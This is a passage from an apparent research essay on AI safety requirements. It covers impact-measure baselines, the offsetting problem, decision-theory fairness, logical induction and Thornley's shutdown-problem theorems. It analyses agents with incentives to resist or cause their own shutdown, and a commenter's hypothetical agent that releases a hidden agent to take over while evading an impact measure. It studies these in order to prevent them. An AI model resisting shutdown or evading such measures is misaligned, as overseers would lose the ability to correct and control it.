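Unreachability passed the sushi test for a poor reason. The agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't favor any action over another. In a third environment, where the agent had to push a box out of the way without trapping the box in a corner, the choice of baseline made no difference.

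In the vase world, an agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98, so the task was easy and the penalty led agents to put the vase back. Poor tuning can't explain the failures either, since the researchers had picked the best weight for each measure. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that separate experiments for the relative reachability and attainable utility papers gave similar results, and it treats stepwise inaction as simply the better baseline.

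This is good evidence that the stepwise baseline stops an agent from undoing its own success. But a well-behaved agent didn't need to undo anything in any of these three worlds, so the experiments could not show whether the same baseline would also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself.

### The door

Krakovna herself, writing as Vika (2020), raised that objection in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. It concerns delayed effects, which the simplest stepwise baseline misses. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break whatever the agent does in the step before it lands, so the baseline gives no penalty for the break. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on and compare that with the same prediction from the baseline state. The penalty for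 the broken vase then comes when the agent lets go of it.

Now suppose that the agent's task is to go to a shop. It has to open the front door to leave, and if it doesn't close the door, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, worked through this case. If we count a broken vase as 10 and ignore everything else, the penalties come out like this:

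| Comparison | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, only losses count | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, every change counts | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction since the start, compared on arrival at the shop | 10 | 0 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 10 when it opens the door, because the vase will now break by default. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door saves the vase but does not cancel the earlier penalty. If the agent is penalized for every change, closing the door adds a second penalty, because an intact vase now differs from the default. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, since the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home.

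Vika's post has a more serious example with the same structure. An agent accelerates a car towards its destination, and the car then keeps moving unless the agent intervenes. A red light and a pedestrian are ahead. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and this penalty is the same whether or not it later stops. By the time the car reaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent would probably incur a further penalty for braking.

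These are counterexamples to the claim that the requirement is necessary. An acceptable impact measure should give an agent a reason to close the door and stop the car, so it would fail a requirement that forbids any incentive to undo earlier actions.

The stepwise baseline also seems to miss some offsetting that ought to be forbidden. Turner's device, for example, saves the vase and then puts it back. With inaction rollouts, the agent compares the results of pressing the button with the results of not pressing it, and the vase ends up broken in both cases. The agent may therefore receive a smaller penalty for using the device than for saving the vase properly. If so, the repair has a missing requirement as well as an unreasonable one.

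### Separating the purpose from the by-products

Putting the vase back and closing the door both undo something the agent did earlier. But saving the vase was the purpose of the task, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Under a narrower requirement, the agent would have no reason to undo the task's intended result but would still have a reason to undo harmful by-products.

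Vika proposed splitting these two jobs between the inaction baseline, which would encourage the agent to undo its effects in general, and the reward, which would protect the purpose of the task. Designers can't list everything an agent should avoid, but they already have to specify what it should achieve. The proposal would remove "no offsetting" from the list of desiderata for baselines and make a narrower version of it a requirement on the reward.

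Designers could meet it by rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. In the conveyor-belt example, they would replace the single reward of 50 with a reward of 5 for every step in which the vase is safely off the belt. Keeping the vase safe for ten steps now scores 10 × (5 − λ), and putting it back after one step scores 5 − λ. If λ is below 5, keeping the vase safe is best. If λ is above 5, both plans score less than zero and the agent does nothing. Either way, the agent no longer gains by saving the vase and then putting it back on the belt.

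For tasks where this is not feasible, Vika suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns its reward. After the agent saves the vase, its effects would be compared with a world in which it does nothing further and the vase stays safe. On the way to the shop, the agent has not yet earned a reward, so the baseline is still the house with its door closed. This gives the right answer in both cases, but only if the agent is rewarded solely for completing the task. If designers also gave it a small reward for opening the door, to help it learn, the baseline would restart with the door open.

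Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections to paying for every step in which the task is done:

1. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of reaching and staying in those states.
2. Some tasks have no clear point of completion, and the agent earns reward throughout.
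3. The agent has a new reason to avoid shutdown, because it goes on earning after the work is finished.

The example shows the last of these. With λ at 1, the agent gains 4 for each step in which the vase is safe, so it loses 20 if it is switched off after five steps. Under the original reward, it had nothing more to gain after step 1. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem and needed a new baseline that would allow desirable offsetting and prevent the undesirable kind.

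### How much the measure must know about people

The agent can't apply the narrower requirement by looking only at the physical world. Suppose the designers sent the agent to air the house. Opening the door would then be the purpose of the task, and closing it immediately would defeat that purpose. The door moves the same way as before, so the agent has to know what the task is for.

This is much less than knowing human values in general, and the reward already contains some of it. The impact measure can therefore stay value-agnostic, as Turner wanted, if the reward describes the purpose of the task well enough. Lindner and colleagues doubted that it usually will. People want a task done because of its consequences, and for all but simple tasks designers cannot assign a reward to each consequence. In the cancer example, if the reward covers only the disease, the inaction baseline gives the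 agent a reason to let the patient die on the original date. To remove that reason, the designers have to reward the patient's survival too, which amounts to stating what people value about a cure.

A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether the baseline should distinguish good default outcomes from bad ones, such as a dead pedestrian. Krakovna answered that a baseline describes what happens by default, so that the agent is not penalized for things it didn't cause. Specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

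Stuart Armstrong thought the pedestrian example showed the need for a measure that takes more account of what it is measuring, since killing a pedestrian is bad and startling a pigeon into flight is fine. Krakovna disagreed, saying that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo both effects, and the distance should make the pedestrian count for more, because killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. Koen Holtman doubted that counting options could capture how people weigh a human life against the lives of some number of pigeons or cats.

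By the end of the exchange, their views were closer than they had first seemed. Krakovna still wanted to use as little of this knowledge as possible but agreed that impact measures would probably need some. She hoped that agents could learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner thought that such knowledge was unnecessary for preventing an agent from seizing power but necessary for avoiding every undesirable side effect. So an agent must know its task to distinguish purpose from by-product, and it probably must know something about people to decide which by-products are worth cleaning up.

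### Later work

To decide which by-products matter, Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper considers what people might want done next, and gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to complete an unknown second task. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus because someone may later want to put flowers in it. To discourage interference, the bonus depends on whichever is slower at the second task, the agent or an imaginary agent that did nothing during the first. If the agent could reach a future goal in three steps and the imaginary one would need five, the bonus is calculated from five steps, so the agent gains nothing by being faster.

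In their gridworlds, an exact version of this method avoided both interference and side effects wherever they could run it. In the largest world they could run only an approximation, which averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. None of the worlds included the door, so the case for letting agents undo their by-products is based on the worked example, not an experiment. The method also uses the inaction baseline, so it still needs a suitable reward to stop the agent from putting the vase back on the belt.

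*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) applies a similar idea to robots that carry out a series of tasks. In one example, a robot has to move a white block out of its way. A planner that considers only the current task drops the block in the blue region, where it obstructs the next task. The anticipatory planner moves it straight to the white region, which takes slightly more effort now. The robot avoids leaving a mess because it estimates how much the mess would hinder later tasks, not because it follows a rule about undoing its effects. But it needs to know what sorts of task are likely to follow, which is again information about what people want.

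Later work has also kept the comparison with a default action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from 2026, describes attainable utility preservation as comparing each action with a fixed baseline action and penalising gains in ability as well as losses. If the baseline action is to do nothing, adjusting the penalty weight λ as the system runs can't solve the problem of the door. When the agent is standing outside, leaving the door open matches the baseline and closing it is a change, so no positive weight gives the agent a reason to close it. The paper's method also allows actions to be scored by something other than attainable utility, and one of those alternatives might give the agent a reason to close the door.

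## Showing that a requirement asks too much

"No offsetting" turned out to be unreasonable because an agent that closes the door behind it is acceptable and fails the requirement. Researchers often have to judge a requirement without such a clear case. Here are the main kinds of evidence that a requirement is unreasonable, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
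|---|---|---|
| Every proposal so far fails the requirement | Nobody has found a way to meet it | Whether there is a way |
| Someone conjectures that it conflicts with other requirements | There is a specific conflict to prove or refute | Whether the conflict is real |
| An acceptable proposal fails it | The requirement as worded is not necessary | How much of it to keep |
| A proof shows that nothing meets it, alone or together with others | It has to change, or one of the others does | Which one, and how |

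Repeated failure to meet a requirement is weak evidence that it asks too much, because someone may succeed later. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no agent that met all five of their requirements for the shutdown button, but four years later Holtman described one that did, at least in a mathematical model.

A proof that requirements conflict is the hardest kind of evidence to dispute, but it can be less specific than an acceptable proposal that fails a requirement. The door example shows that "no offsetting" is unreasonable, whereas a proof that five requirements conflict wouldn't show which of them is.

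### Shah's three requirements

The critic who raised the AlphaGo example and designed the constant penalty was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Both arguments came from a broader doubt, which he summarised in 2019. He thought it would be hard for an impact measure to satisfy three requirements at once:

- **Objectivity:** the measure does not depend on human values.
- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophe.
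- **Usefulness:** the AI system can still do useful things.

Shah thought that work on impact measures clearly aimed at objectivity and safety but usually included little about usefulness, and he expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two.

If safety means preventing whatever people *might* have considered a catastrophe, the Go example extends to a proof of the conflict. For any useful action an AI system could take, people could have had values that made it a catastrophe. A safety measure that ignores people's values would therefore have to forbid every useful action.

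Turner claimed only that a measure could be safe for people as they are. Nobody has proved a conflict under that reading, so Shah's claim remains a conjecture.

The first of Turner's two replies was that the criticism did not seem falsifiable, though he added that he might have misunderstood it. Shah had said that if people had cared about never losing at Go, they would probably have found arguments that AlphaGo clearly had a high impact. Turner's complaint is fair about that remark, because if people call an event high-impact whenever they dislike it, no event can count against the idea that impact depends on values. But a single measure that satisfies all three requirements would refute the conjecture itself. It would be hard to confirm that a measure prevents *every* catastrophe, but that is just as much a problem for someone who claims to have found such a measure.

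Turner's other reply was to challenge critics to describe a terrible outcome that has a low objective impact.

### The scenarios offered in answer

One commenter described a world in which increasingly powerful AI systems make everything change faster. In this world, people understand less and less of what is happening, rely on AI to get anything done, and feel unable to pause because they expect others to carry on. The commenter asked in what sense this outcome has more objective impact than what people want from AI, such as help with negotiating agreements and improving institutions.

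This isn't quite what Turner asked for, because the terrible outcome has an enormous impact. But the good outcome does too, so a measure strict enough to prevent the terrible outcome might also prevent the good one. The example is therefore better evidence of a conflict between safety and usefulness than of a catastrophe that the measure would miss.

Turner answered that each low-impact agent could change the world only by a small, bounded amount, which might slow things down. He wanted a measure under which the combined impact of several agents would be no more than the sum of their separate allowances. Even then, a thousand agents could have a thousand times the impact of one, so people would also need to limit the number of agents.

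Another commenter tried to meet the challenge by imagining an agent that can release a second agent onto the internet without hindering its own task. The second agent quietly takes over the universe while making sure that the impact measure registers no change. Turner replied that this would affect how well other agents could pursue their goals, which his measure penalises. The commenter said that the hidden agent would replace any resources it took and help anyone it had hindered, so that the effects cancelled out. Turner then pointed to another part of his proposal, which penalises actions that do not serve the agent's goal. The commenter suggested making the hidden agent slightly helpful, and Turner acknowledged that some of the details were still open.

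It is unclear what this scenario shows. The more completely the hidden agent reverses its effects, the less clear it is that anything terrible has happened. The commenter's underlying point was that no impact measure is perfect, so the harm could be in whatever the measure leaves out. That may well be right, but it only offers a way to construct a counterexample once someone has specified a measure, and doesn't yet describe a particular catastrophe.

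Krakovna had a different reason for suspecting a conflict. The physical world is full of changes that nobody cares about, such as the movements of air molecules, and a measure that knows nothing about human values might consist mostly of these. Small actions also have large, unpredictable consequences. If someone takes a different route to work, different people may eventually be born, so strictly speaking there are no low-impact actions. We could ignore effects that are hard to predict, but then an agent might have a reason to cause harm in unpredictable ways. (Turner objected that his own measure depends on an agent's ability to achieve goals and doesn't compare states of the world.)

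Krakovna concluded that it might be impossible for an impact measure to be both useful and truly value-agnostic. But she didn't think value-agnosticism mattered much in itself, as long as designing an impact measure was easier than teaching an AI system human values in general.

Her version is more reasonable, but it loses part of the original requirement's purpose. A measure could be much easier to design and still depend on learned values, so it might not provide the insurance that Turner wanted. The weaker requirement should also include the condition that the measure works even if the attempt to teach human values fails.

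### Turner withdraws his list

Turner later wrote that he no longer thought his sixteen requirements should be "our guiding star", although he thought Shah's three were about right. He said that people who argued about requirements were really arguing about whether each one would lead to good results, and that they probably had different results in mind. He wanted to start from the goal instead.

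People give an agent a goal, the agent acts, and they correct the goal if it does the wrong thing. Turner saw two ways for this to go badly wrong. The agent could change the world so that what people really want becomes impossible or much harder to achieve, or it could gain so much power that they can no longer correct it. He proposed asking which designs naturally prevent both.

This doesn't show that any of the sixteen was unreasonable, since Turner stopped using the list as a guide without giving a counterexample to each entry. It also doesn't show that Shah's three requirements conflict. Someone can agree that a good impact measure needs to meet all three and still expect to find one that does.

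### A requirement that no program can meet

A requirement can be impossible to meet even on its own. One example is the requirement that a decision-making program do at least as well as any other program on every decision problem, which sounds like a natural definition of the best program.

But for any program, we can construct a problem that pays it 0 and pays every other program 100. With two programs, A and B, the results look like this:

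| | Problem that punishes A | Problem that punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| A's payment | 0 | 100 |
| B's payment | 100 | 0 |

Each program does worse than the other on one problem. The same construction works for every possible program, so none meets the requirement, and there is no need to test particular ones.

The problem that punishes A checks only whether the program is A, regardless of what it chooses. If we add a comment to A's code, the new program makes all the same choices but receives 100. The proof therefore doesn't show that all programs are equally good at making decisions. We wanted to know which program chooses well, so a better requirement would leave out problems in which the choice makes no difference.

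### The restriction to fair problems

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a restriction of this kind. They accepted that no decision theory can outperform all others in every setting, but hoped that one might match or outperform all its rivals on "fair" problems. They informally defined a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem.

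They needed the restriction to defend their theory, functional decision theory. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and recommends the output that would have the best results wherever that function is computed, including inside someone's prediction of the agent. Its main rival, causal decision theory, takes any earlier prediction as fixed and recommends the action that would cause the best results.

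The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take both a transparent box and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. The transparent box contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice can't change what is in them. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. On average, agents who take only the opaque box receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and those who take both receive $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

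Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also enrich everyone who follows the theory of always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt the theory for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that we already know alphabetical choice is a bad theory because it does badly almost everywhere else. That record can explain away an isolated success, but assuming from the start that taking one box is irrational would beg the question. They also pointed out that Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision.

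### Is the restriction principled?

The three questions from the case of the polyhedra apply here. One is whether the exclusion has a reason independent of the theory it protects, and it does. A decision theory gives advice about what to choose, so a problem that rewards people according to their theory, whatever they choose, is a poor test of that advice. Yudkowsky and Soares also applied this reason to cases where it didn't help them. They agreed that causal decision theory would lose if someone punished agents for using it, and did not count this against the theory.

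The argument for the restricted claim also uses this reason, at least in outline. If the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, an agent that finds the behaviour with the best outcome can't do worse than any other agent. The argument fails if two agents can behave the same way and receive different amounts.

The claim could be false, since someone might find a fair problem on which functional decision theory does worse than a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares said they had not been able to construct one that was intuitively fair.

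So the restriction is better than monster-barring, but its definition has a serious gap, which they described in a footnote. Fiona is an agent that follows functional decision theory, and Carl is one that follows causal decision theory. Suppose we copy Fiona and punish anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, but Carl might win.

We can turn this into another impossibility proof. Suppose any program that chooses without randomness must press one of two buttons, and a hidden copy of it faces the same choice. Anyone who presses the same button as the copy gets 0, and anyone who presses the other gets 100. The program always presses the same button as its copy, so it gets 0, while a rival that presses the other button gets 100. Payment depends only on which button someone presses, so the problem seems to meet the informal definition of fairness. If it does, no program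 of this kind can match all its rivals on fair problems. The restriction stops us from punishing a program by name, but we can still punish it for making the same choice as its copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought this game was intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggested comparing her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They admitted they had no principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

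We could call a problem fair only if every agent has the same possible outcomes to choose from, but this definition depends on what would have happened if Fiona had acted differently, which the two theories disagree about. On one theory, Fiona would get 0 whichever button she pressed, because her copy would press it too. Carl can get 100, so the game would be unfair. A causal decision theorist would say that the copy has already pressed, say, the left button, so Fiona would have received 100 by pressing the right one. On that view, she had the same options as Carl and chose badly.

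Until someone finds a better definition, the restriction is reliable only in clear cases. Most people can see why a prize for using a particular theory is unfair. In less clear cases, such as the game with Fiona's copy, a defender could call a problem unfair just because their theory loses. One safeguard is to decide whether a problem is fair before working out which theory wins.

### Learning from examples

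In other cases, each requirement seems reasonable alone, but they cannot all be met together. The best example comes from the study of logical uncertainty, which is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with uncertainty about mathematical facts we haven't calculated. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since anything implies a true mathematical statement. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure that the digit is 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

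Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collected seventeen requirements that people had proposed for reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. Four of them matter here:

- **Computable approximability:** a computer program can assign the probabilities and keep refining them.
- **Coherence in the limit:** the probabilities that this process approaches are logically consistent. Theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
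- **Non-dogmatism:** the reasoner is not certain of anything, true or false, without a proof.
- **Gaifman inductivity:** as the reasoner sees more and more cases of a true general statement, approaching all of them, its belief in the statement approaches certainty.

Gaifman inductivity, which the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, applies to Π₁ statements. These have the form "for every x, ψ(x)", where a computer can check each case. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable that someone who kept checking even numbers forever and never found an exception should become more and more confident of the conjecture.

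### What Sawin and Demski proved

Garrabrant and colleagues report that no method can satisfy computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity together. A rough proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose a program satisfies all three. It eventually sees every case of every true Π₁ statement, so its probability for each of these statements approaches 1.
2. Imagine a device, called a halting oracle, that can tell us whether any given program will ever stop. It would let us calculate the limit of each probability as accurately as we liked, by telling us whether a search for another large change would ever find one.
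3. We could then go through every statement of arithmetic in turn and accept either the statement or its negation, whichever was more probable given what we had already accepted. (If the two were about equally probable, either would do.) The result would be a consistent theory that settled every question in arithmetic and included all true Π₁ statements.
4. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that nobody could produce such a theory, even with a halting oracle. So the program can't exist.

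In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a related result that assumes much less coherence. They showed that no computer program can approximate a set of ideal beliefs that is non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and coherent in a very weak sense.

*New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes what goes wrong when a program's confidence in each true Π₁ statement approaches certainty and its beliefs have some plausible coherence properties. There are then short, true Π₂ statements to which the program gives arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", as in the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. The result does not show whether such a program would disbelieve this particular conjecture.

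Sawin and Demski's result is a more serious problem than a clash of wording, such as the one between Gaifman inductivity and a strict reading of non-dogmatism. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a Π₁ statement, because it means that no proof, of any length, leads to a contradiction. If it is true, Peano arithmetic can't prove it, so Gaifman inductivity requires near-certainty where strict non-dogmatism forbids it. We could fix that clash by allowing certainty after seeing every case. We can't fix the conflict that Sawin and Demski found in the same way, because nobody wants a reasoner to disbelieve true statements.

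The theorem does not show that Gaifman inductivity by itself is unreasonable. Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who also advocated it, had defined a set of probabilities with many attractive properties. No computer program can approximate them, but that might not matter to someone who only wanted to describe an ideal reasoner.

### A proof depends on its assumptions

An impossibility proof may also assume something that the list never asked for. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how someone can manipulate certain reasoners by telling them only true things. If a reasoner learns that A implies B, it rules out A being true and B being false, so its probability for A falls and its probability for B rises.

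Suppose a reasoner gives A and ten other statements a probability of 1/2 each, independently. If it then learns that A implies all ten, its probability for A falls to 1/(1 + 2¹⁰), or about 0.1%. Proving that many other statements imply A raises its probability in the same way, so someone who chooses which implications to prove can push the probability as close to 0 or 1 as they like.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a reasoner, devised by Sam Eisenstat, that nobody can manipulate in this way and whose probabilities still converge to a coherent set. It differs from the reasoners in the earlier proof in what it updates on. That proof was correct, but it did not show that the requirement asks too much, because it applied only to reasoners that updated in a particular way, and the requirement did not specify how they should update.

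Each assumption behind Sawin and Demski's result is either a requirement on the list or a weaker version of one. Rejecting any of the assumptions therefore means rejecting a requirement, so at least one of those requirements has to change.

### What Garrabrant and colleagues kept

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a method that a computer could carry out, at least in principle, so they replaced Gaifman inductivity with a weaker property that serves much of the same purpose.

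Their method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 90% means a price of 90 cents. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trading strategy can exploit. Roughly, a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible profits are not. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than a polynomial.

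Suppose that a very slow program, prg, always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. For each input n, we can prove the statement "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" by running the program, though this might take millions of years. For large enough n, a logical inductor will be nearly certain of the nth statement by day n, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input.

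The market forces this to happen. A trader can wait until one of these statements is priced below 90 cents on its day, buy a share and hold it until the program finishes. The share is then worth $1, so the trader gains at least 10 cents and can start again. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would be unlimited even though the trader never risked more than the price of one share. Prices must therefore be at least 90 cents from some day on. The same argument works for any other price below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property provability induction.

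But the market also prevents the reasoner from becoming certain of the general statement that prg *always* outputs 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the price of this statement approached $1, so that the price of the opposite statement approached zero. A trader could buy one share in the opposite when its price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. Since nobody can prove the general statement, the reasoner can never rule out that each of these shares will be worth $1. The trader's possible profits would then be unlimited, which is not allowed. The probability of the general statement must therefore settle below 1.

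The consistency of Peano arithmetic is a similar example. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for large enough n, a logical inductor based on it is nearly certain by day n that no proof with f(n) or fewer symbols leads to a contradiction. But it never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length.

### What a good weakening preserves

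People want a reasoner to learn from examples mainly so that it can predict further examples. A reasoner that satisfies provability induction can still do this. Once it has had long enough to learn the pattern, it gives a confident answer in advance about what prg will do with a particular input.

The weaker requirement must still exclude bad reasoners, which we can check with degenerate proposals. A lazy reasoner gives every statement a probability of 0 until someone proves it. In the limit it believes every theorem, so it would satisfy a requirement to believe each statement once there is a proof. Provability induction excludes it because the reasoner never believes a statement before there is a proof. A credulous reasoner believes every statement until someone refutes it. It fails too, because provability induction also requires near-certainty that the statements in an efficiently generated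 sequence of refutable statements are false.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a logical inductor still need not assign a particularly high probability to the consistency of its own axioms. For a statement φ that nobody can refute, they guarantee a limiting probability of at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a fixed positive number. The guaranteed minimum for a statement that takes 20 bits is about a thousandth of the minimum for one that takes 10 bits. This guarantee may be far too weak for someone who needs to rely on the general statement of consistency, and not only on its individual cases.

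*Logical Induction* also relies on a weakened form of an older requirement, and this weakening arguably gives up less. Traditional arguments for the laws of probability say that nobody should be able to offer a rational person a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. A bookmaker who knows one mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't can take the reasoner's money, so only someone who knew every mathematical truth would be safe. The list of seventeen therefore requires only that nobody be able to offer a Dutch book in practice.

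Garrabrant and colleagues made this precise by limiting the opponents to efficient traders. A reasoner has no defence against an opponent with unlimited computing time, but it can learn to resist strategies that can be computed efficiently. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, notes that logical inductors were designed to meet only this weakened requirement and computable approximability. Ten of the other requirements, including coherence in the limit and non-dogmatism, follow from these two.

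The weakened requirement allows some strange behaviour because it restricts only what happens in the long run. A logical inductor could give every statement a probability of 0 on day 23, or have nonsensical beliefs for the first billion days, and still count as one. Anyone who wanted to use one would therefore need another requirement about how soon its beliefs become reasonable. The original list requires the method to be efficient enough to use in practice, but Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is not.

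## Choosing what to give up when requirements conflict

After Sawin and Demski proved that some requirements on mathematical reasoning conflict, Garrabrant and colleagues still had to decide which one to weaken. This choice is easier if we know exactly which requirements conflict and what we would lose by dropping each one.

### Reducing the list

A long list may be inconsistent because of only a few entries. To find them, we can go through the list once, setting aside one requirement at a time. If we can prove that those remaining still conflict, we leave it out for good. If we find an example that satisfies all of those remaining, we put it back. The requirements left at the end form a minimal inconsistent set, which means that they can't all hold, but deleting any one of them makes the rest consistent.

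The repair that deletes the fewest requirements can be the worst one. In the earlier case of ten proposals, of which only 1 to 4 were acceptable, proposals 1 to 4 satisfied requirement A, proposals 1, 2 and 5 satisfied B, and proposals 3, 4 and 5 satisfied C. Those three requirements form a minimal inconsistent set, but a list can contain several such sets. If we add a requirement D that only proposals 5 and 6 satisfy, A and D also conflict by themselves, and a repair must resolve both conflicts. Deleting A does so, but then only proposal 5 passes, and it is bad. Deleting C and D removes two requirements instead of one, but leaves proposals 1 and 2, which are good.

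### A conflict in the shutdown problem

Imagine an agent with three possible futures. In S, someone shuts it down early. In X, it runs for a long time. In X+, it runs for just as long and does its job better. Here are five requirements that look reasonable:

1. The agent has no preference between S and X.
2. It has no preference between S and X+.
3. It prefers X+ to X.
4. Its preferences are complete: given any two futures, it likes at least one of them as much as the other.
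5. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

Requirements 1 and 2 are meant to give the agent no reason to delay or cause its shutdown, and requirement 3 makes it useful. An agent prefers A to B if it likes A at least as much as B but does not like B at least as much as A. An agent with no preference between two futures may be indifferent, liking each at least as much as the other, or it may have a gap, liking neither at least as much as the other.

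The contradiction takes four lines:

1. The agent has no preference between S and X, and completeness rules out a gap, so it is indifferent. It therefore likes X at least as much as S.
2. For the same reason it is indifferent between S and X+, so it likes S at least as much as X+.
3. By transitivity, it likes X at least as much as X+.
4. But it prefers X+ to X, so it does not like X at least as much as X+.

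| Deleted | Preferences that meet the other four | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between S and X | S and X+ tie, and both beat X | The agent may cause its own shutdown when X is the best it can do |
| No preference between S and X+ | X+ beats S and X, which tie | The agent resists shutdown whenever it could get X+ |
| X+ preferred to X | All three tie | The agent doesn't care how well it does its job |
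| Completeness | X+ beats X, with a gap between S and each of them | The agent can't rank shutdown against a longer run, so a series of choices may go badly |
| Transitivity | S ties with X and with X+, but X+ beats X | The agent's preferences no longer form a ranking, with the same risk |

Each row gives an example that satisfies the four remaining requirements, so the set is minimal.

The derivation also assumes that the agent's preference between two futures stays the same whatever else it could choose, which isn't one of the five requirements. Without that assumption, an agent offered one pair of options at a time could be indifferent between S and X, indifferent between S and X+, and still pick X+ over X. A set of requirements may look minimal only because one of them was never written down.

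### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents that should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue their goals competently.

His Second Theorem generalizes the derivation above. He illustrates it with an agent whose job is to discover facts. The agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is on offer, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of those pairs.

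The First Theorem connects such preferences to actions. Suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will reliably try to cause one.

The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to interfere with its shutdown button. A useful agent should be patient enough to pass up 50 facts at the first step to discover 101 at the second. But if such an agent expects a shutdown at the second step, it will also give up the 50 facts to prevent that shutdown and get the 101. More patient agents will give up more to prevent a shutdown.

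Thornley used the theorems as a list of candidates for deletion. For each condition he asked whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help to keep the agent under control. He found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes:

- **Thinking ahead.** An agent that didn't consider even the next step would be hard to use for anything.
- **Wanting better chances of preferred outcomes.** This seems necessary for sensible action under uncertainty.
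- **Patience.** Training could reward agents for quick results, but any loss of patience makes them less useful.
- **Not minding button manipulation in itself.** Training could make an agent averse to it. But the agent might learn only to avoid the methods that came up in training, or its aversion might give way when the prize was large enough.
- **The same preferences whatever the options.** Utility indifference gives this up, and Soares and colleagues had already found problems with that proposal.
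- **Completeness.** Thornley decided to explore this one further.

David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the condition about button manipulation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes might likewise want to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that continuing could be disastrous. On this view, Thornley's theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down.

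This is a good reply for agents that care what people want. But Thornley looked for a separate guarantee of shutdown because he expected it to be hard to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly obedient agent is still far from one that would cause an existential catastrophe despite an emphatic warning. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. The two philosophers disagree about how badly training could go wrong, and the theorems cannot settle that question.

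### Giving up completeness

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent prefers a good run to a bad run of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so lacking a preference between two options means picking between them at random.

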